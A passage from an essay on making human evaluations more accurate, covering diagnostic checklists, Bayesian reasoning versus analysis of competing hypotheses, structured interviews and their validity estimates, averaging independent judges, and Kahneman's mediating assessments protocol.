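The fall from 49 to 43 per cent could be due to chance, but the rise to 75 per cent could not. The list helped by supplying an answer the students might not have thought of. It did not make them more careful in general, since they ordered no more tests than the others and were no better at judging whether they were right. A hospital should therefore expect a checklist to help when the correct diagnosis is on it, and otherwise to have no effect or perhaps do some harm.

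Checklists that remind doctors about biases are less useful. In 2014, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues reported a trial with 191 medical students, some of whom had learned to check for particular errors, such as ending the search after finding one problem. The training did not reduce those errors. A pilot can look to see whether the flaps are in position, but a doctor has no comparable way to check whether she has stopped searching too soon. If she has missed a second illness, she will probably think her search was complete.

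### What the useful methods supply

The methods that work tend to make evaluators consider something specific they would not have thought of, such as a particular disease or an opposite result. Reminders to be objective or to watch for bias give them nothing specific to consider. This also explains why ACH improved the analysts' understanding of which facts mattered. When they compared each fact with all four tribes, they saw something they would otherwise have overlooked.

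But evaluators also need a sound way to combine what they have noticed, and ACH gives them a bad rule for doing so. Bayesian reasoning provides a better one for problems with usable numbers. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which Mandel asked intelligence analysts to estimate the probabilities of two hypotheses and then choose between them. Only 53 per cent consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams, which sort cases into groups much as natural frequencies do, 83 per cent did so. This was a modest test of consistency, but ACH did not pass a similar one in the graffiti experiment.

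When there are no usable numbers, carefully examining both sides may be the best evaluators can do. In 2010, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues found that recent experience with one disease led some hospital doctors in Rotterdam to misdiagnose similar-looking cases. The doctors corrected many of these errors when they reviewed each case and listed the findings that supported their diagnosis, those that contradicted it, and those they would have expected but did not see, then did the same for alternative diagnoses. This resembles the first three steps of ACH, without the count.

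An intelligence agency could try the same combination. Its analysts would list the hypotheses as a group, note what each one leads them to expect, and identify the evidence the conclusion depends on. In place of the count, they would estimate how common each kind of event has been and how probable the main evidence is under each hypothesis, then have a computer apply Bayes' rule. The estimates would often be guesses, but a colleague could challenge a guess of 40 per cent more easily than a score of −1. The agency could randomly assign teams to use this method, ACH or no set method on forecasts that can be checked within a year, and then compare their accuracy.

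## Whether scoring separately and averaging helps

Analysis of competing hypotheses leaves one analyst or team to weigh all the evidence at once. Hiring panels and grant agencies can instead have evaluators score separate qualities before forming an overall opinion, or have several people judge the same case and average their scores. Separate scoring should limit the halo effect, in which a general impression colours every score, and averaging should reduce noise.

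### How a structured interview works

Most employers interview applicants by having a conversation and rating them at the end. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) explain that an interviewer's first impression tends to shape the questions she asks, and that it changes slowly even if later answers contradict it. For example, an interviewer who takes an applicant for an extrovert will ask questions that confirm it.

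A structured interview limits this freedom. Suppose Ms Green's law firm wants to hire another lawyer. Before anyone applies, the firm chooses six qualities, writes questions about each, and describes what a weak, an adequate and a strong answer would contain. Ms Green asks every applicant the same questions in the same order. She scores each quality before moving to the next, and forms an overall view only after scoring all six.

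An applicant's charming story about calming an angry client might add 6 points to his score for dealing with people. That alone would raise the average of his six scores by 1 point, but a halo that added 6 points to every score would raise the average by 6. The written descriptions make a halo less likely because Ms Green has to compare each answer with a standard. She still remembers the story, though, so the firm would get more protection by having different interviewers score different qualities.

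Kahneman designed an early version for the Israeli army in 1956, after noticing that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. He told the interviewers to score six qualities instead: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride". He remembered their reaction as almost a mutiny. In the Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, he recalls one of them complaining, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after the six ratings and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

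The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old interviews had. The judgement made with closed eyes was also useful, and combining it with the scores worked best. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony conclude that intuition becomes much more accurate if people delay it until the end of a structured process. The army's results don't show that the delay caused the improvement, because Kahneman changed the questions and the scoring at the same time. Better questions might have improved the interviewers' intuitive judgements even if they had made them before scoring.

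### How well interviews predict performance

Psychologists measure an interview's validity by the correlation between applicants' ratings and their later performance at work, usually as judged by a supervisor. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated this correlation at .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered these figures to .42 and .19 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. With the lower figures, if ratings and performance both follow bell curves, a structured interview would identify the better of two random applicants about 64 times in 100 and an unstructured one about 56 times, compared with 50 for guessing.

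The figures changed mainly because of a correction for range restriction. A firm that hires only people who interview well can measure job performance only among people with fairly high interview scores. This narrow range weakens the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing employees, who had usually been chosen by some other method. Their scores on the new interview were probably almost as varied as applicants' scores. Earlier researchers had calculated a large correction from the minority of studies that tested applicants and then applied it to all the studies.

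A follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lowered the figure for tests of general mental ability from .31 to .23 but left both interview figures unchanged. The interview figures are still disputed. In *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (2013), Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt analysed older data with different corrections and found that unstructured interviews predicted job performance better.

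| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | .51 | .38 |
| Sackett and colleagues | .42 | .19 |
| Oh and colleagues, before corrections | .27 | .19 |
| Oh and colleagues, after corrections | .45 | .56 |

Two adjustments reversed the order of structured and unstructured interviews. Studies with disappointing results for structured interviews seemed to be missing from the literature, so Oh and colleagues added 19 imaginary ones, which cut the structured figure from .27 to .20. They then corrected for range restriction and for errors in the supervisors' ratings. These corrections nearly tripled the unstructured figure but little more than doubled the structured one, because their method makes a larger correction when interviewers' ratings are less reliable.

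The large correction is hard to justify if most of the studies tested existing employees. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), the reply by Sackett's team to later objections from Oh and others, argues that strong restriction is uncommon, so leaving out the correction usually causes only a modest underestimate. The warning about missing studies is more serious, but a newer set of 91 studies, only ten of them also in the older data, shows a wider gap before any correction (.36 against .13). Structured interviews therefore probably predict performance better, though how much better is uncertain.

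It is also unclear how much of the advantage of structured interviews comes from reducing the halo effect. Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, tested whether structured interviews do better only because interviewers agree more, and found mixed support. Structured interviews may also do better because they ask about more useful things. *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews*, an analysis of 338 ratings from 47 studies, indicates that structured and unstructured interviews tend to measure different qualities.

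Similar evidence comes from forensic psychology. Evaluators assessing whether someone will become violent can form an overall impression or first go through a fixed list of risk factors. Acklin and Velasquez cite a review in which structured judgements predicted later violence better than unstructured ones. Evaluators who made their own final judgement after going through the list did about as well as formulas in most comparisons, which fits Kahneman's experience with the army.

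### What averaging can and cannot do

The mean squared error of a single judge is bias² + noise². If n judges score a case independently and someone averages their scores, it becomes:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

Averaging separate scores leaves the judges' shared bias unchanged, but their individual deviations partly cancel out. With n judges, the deviation of the average score is the sum of their deviations divided by n. Squaring that sum gives each judge's squared deviation, which averages noise², plus products of different judges' deviations, which average zero if the judges are independent. The squared deviation of the average score therefore averages (n × noise²)/n², or noise²/n.

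Suppose that the judges have a bias of 4 points and a noise of 6.

| Independent judges | Bias² | Noise²/n | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 9 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 36 | 16 | 1 | 17 |

Averaging four judges' scores cuts the error by more than half, but adding more judges can't bring it below 16. The second judge reduces the error by 18, while going from nine judges to 36 reduces it by only 3. An agency that already has four judges would gain more by halving their bias than by adding judges, since halving the bias would lower the error from 25 to 13.

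On Sackett's figures, averaging any number of unstructured interviews would not make them as valid as one structured interview, although Oh and colleagues cite a calculation from Schmidt and Zimmerman's article that three or four would be enough. Averaging improves validity only by removing disagreement between interviewers, so its limit is the validity of one interview divided by the square root of its reliability. Sackett's figures put validity at .19 for an unstructured interview and .42 for a structured one. Oh and colleagues estimate the reliability of unstructured interviews at .71, which gives a limit of .19/√.71, or about .23. Without their correction for range restriction, the reliability is about .37 and the limit about .31, still well short of .42. If Sackett's figures are right, a firm with bad questions should improve them before it pays for more interviewers.

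A person can average her own estimates, but this helps less than averaging with someone else's. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions and then asked for a second guess. Averaging the two guesses helped about a tenth as much as averaging with another person's guess, or about a third as much if the second guess came three weeks later. A referee's second score shares most of the errors in her first, especially while she still remembers her reasons.

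### Why judges should score before they talk

The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If they discuss a proposal first, a confident opening speaker may pull everyone's score in the same direction. The products of their deviations then no longer average zero. If the correlation between any two judges' deviations is r, the error becomes:

mean squared error = bias² + noise² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

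With a correlation of .5, the average of four judges' scores has an error of 16 + 36 × 0.625, or 38.5, instead of 25. Adding more such judges can't bring the error below 34, which is the error for two judges who score independently.

In a 2017 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health score the same grant applications. After discussion, reviewers' scores agreed more within each panel but less between panels. An applicant's result therefore depended more on which panel reviewed the application, although each panel had reason to feel surer of its verdict.

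Discussion can also improve judgements by bringing out facts that only one person knows, or by exposing a mistake that several have made. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues showed this in a study, published in 2018, of more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants answered general-knowledge questions alone, and then many of them discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Averaging so many individual answers had removed nearly all the noise, so the groups must have reduced a shared bias.

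One of the differences between the two studies is that the height of a tower has a correct answer, which one member may roughly know, while the merit of a grant proposal is much harder to check. But both studies are compatible with a simple rule that judges write down their scores before they talk. The agency then has independent scores to average, and can still let judges revise them when a colleague points out something they missed. If it keeps the original and revised scores, it can also see how much the discussion changed them.

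### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony combined separate scoring and independent judgement in what they call the mediating assessments protocol. They wrote it for business decisions such as whether to buy a competitor, but a research agency could use it to decide whether to fund a five-year study of flood defences:

1. Before reading the proposal, the agency chooses a few qualities to assess, such as the method, the importance of the question, the team and the budget. It puts the method first, because a study that can't answer its question isn't worth funding.
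2. A different person examines each quality, using only the facts that bear on it, and gives it a rating. The rating states how strongly these facts favour funding, leaving aside how much the quality matters.
3. The ratings are percentiles based on earlier proposals. "Better than 80 per cent of the teams we have seen" is clearer than "strong", which can mean different things to different readers.
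4. The panel discusses one quality at a time. Members first consider each rating on their own, then decide together whether to change it.
5. Nobody comments on the proposal as a whole until the panel has rated every quality, unless someone discovers a fatal problem such as faked data.
6. The chair displays all the ratings together. Only then do members discuss whether to fund the study, and vote.

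Suppose the final ratings are 35 for the method, 80 for importance, 90 for the team and 60 for the budget. In an ordinary meeting, the team's reputation might have made the method look better than it was. With separate ratings, members can still choose to back an excellent team with a weak method, but they can't easily overlook the weakness.

According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that one essential purpose of the mediating assessments protocol is "basically to delay intuition". *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from the book *Noise*, states that he and his colleagues designed it primarily to reduce noise.

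The protocol leaves the last step to intuition. Its designers advise against giving each quality a fixed weight and calculating a total, because executives dislike this and because qualities may interact. But the evidence on hiring and university admissions favours calculation. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies that compared formulas with experts who combined the same information in their heads, and the formulas predicted job performance more than 50 per cent better. The agency could compromise, as Kahneman did in the army, by calculating an average and then adding the panel's overall impression as one more score, so that intuition has some influence but can't outweigh the other scores.

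No known trial has tested the whole protocol. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony offer direct evidence from only one venture capital firm, whose members said the method saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. People who have chosen a new method are likely to think well of it, and nobody knows what the firm would have decided without it. The designers wrote that measuring the effects would take years. For now, the main reason to expect the protocol to work is that similar steps seem to help in interviews, where employers have compared ratings with later performance for thousands of people.

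### What the methods cost

The protocol's designers say it adds little work, since a company preparing to buy another has to examine the same topics anyway. Averaging interviews takes more time. Four people who each interview ten applicants for an hour spend 40 hours, compared with ten for a single interviewer. In the example above, averaging four interviews would cut the mean squared error from 52 to 25. That may justify the extra hours when hiring a judge or a surgeon, but not a temporary assistant.

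Separate scores can also look more precise than they are. If four independent judges each score with a noise of 6 points, their average has a noise of 3. Two equally good applicants would receive averages at least 2 points apart about 64 per cent of the time. A panel that appoints the applicant with 74 points over the one with 72 may therefore be doing little better than tossing a coin, although the numbers make its choice look objective. It would do better to treat such applicants as tied and look for further evidence.

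A structured interview may also consistently measure the wrong thing. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, give the example of a brilliant tax accountant who seems distant and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival. They also think some questions overload applicants. Someone asked to describe a past success has to understand the question, search her memory, compare several experiences, recall the details of the best one and turn them into a story, all within moments. An interviewer could help by asking for this in smaller steps. The choice of qualities can be wrong too. A modern army, for example, would be unlikely to include "masculine pride".

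These problems may help explain why structured interviews work much better in some places than in others. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten, the validity of structured interviews is below .18, which is slightly lower than the average for unstructured interviews. Huffcutt and Murphy note that "structured" covers as many as 18 features, of which a typical interview uses about six. An employer that adopts a structured interview should therefore check whether its own scores predict performance, and change the questions if they don't.

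The hardest problem to detect is an evaluator who makes up her mind first and then chooses scores to match. The forensic experts who thought they were working for the prosecution used standard instruments, yet their scores still leaned towards the prosecution. Ms Green could decide within a minute that she likes an applicant and then mark every answer generously. Uniformly high scores would not prove this, because some applicants are good at everything. The firm can make this kind of scoring harder by having her submit each score, with a note of what the applicant said, before she asks the next question. A colleague could then rescore the answers from the notes alone.

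### Training or a better procedure?

An institution with a limited budget may have to choose between training its evaluators and changing how they work. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. In 32 of the experiments, researchers tried to change how people think, through training, warnings or feedback. In another 62, they changed the task or how they presented the information, and in six they did both. None of the 100 experiments directly compared the two approaches.

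Comparing results across separate experiments is a poor substitute, because the people, tasks and measures all differ. Of the experiments on changing how people think, 72 per cent took place in a laboratory, compared with 39 per cent of those on changing the task. Many of the experiments on changing the task also have little to do with evaluation. Researchers often made the better option the default, for example by enrolling employees in a savings plan unless they opted out. This works only if somebody already knows which option is better, and a hiring panel meets to work that out.

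A few of the experiments are closer to an evaluator's work. In 2016, Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found that comparing job candidates side by side, instead of one at a time, reduced gender bias and drew attention to each candidate's own performance. In 2020, Rosanna Nagtegaal and colleagues reduced anchoring in staff appraisals by having people consider the opposite. Both methods cost little, but these experiments don't show which would help a particular panel more, or whether using both would help further.

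Fasolo and colleagues propose, as an idea for future research, that training suits complex or unfamiliar decisions, while changes to the task suit stable situations in which an expert can identify the best choice beforehand. This leaves out much of what a hiring panel or grant agency could do, since fixed questions and independent scores can improve a decision without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. Only two of the 100 experiments in their review studied groups, and both tested ways of changing how people think, so the review offers almost no evidence on how best to run a panel.
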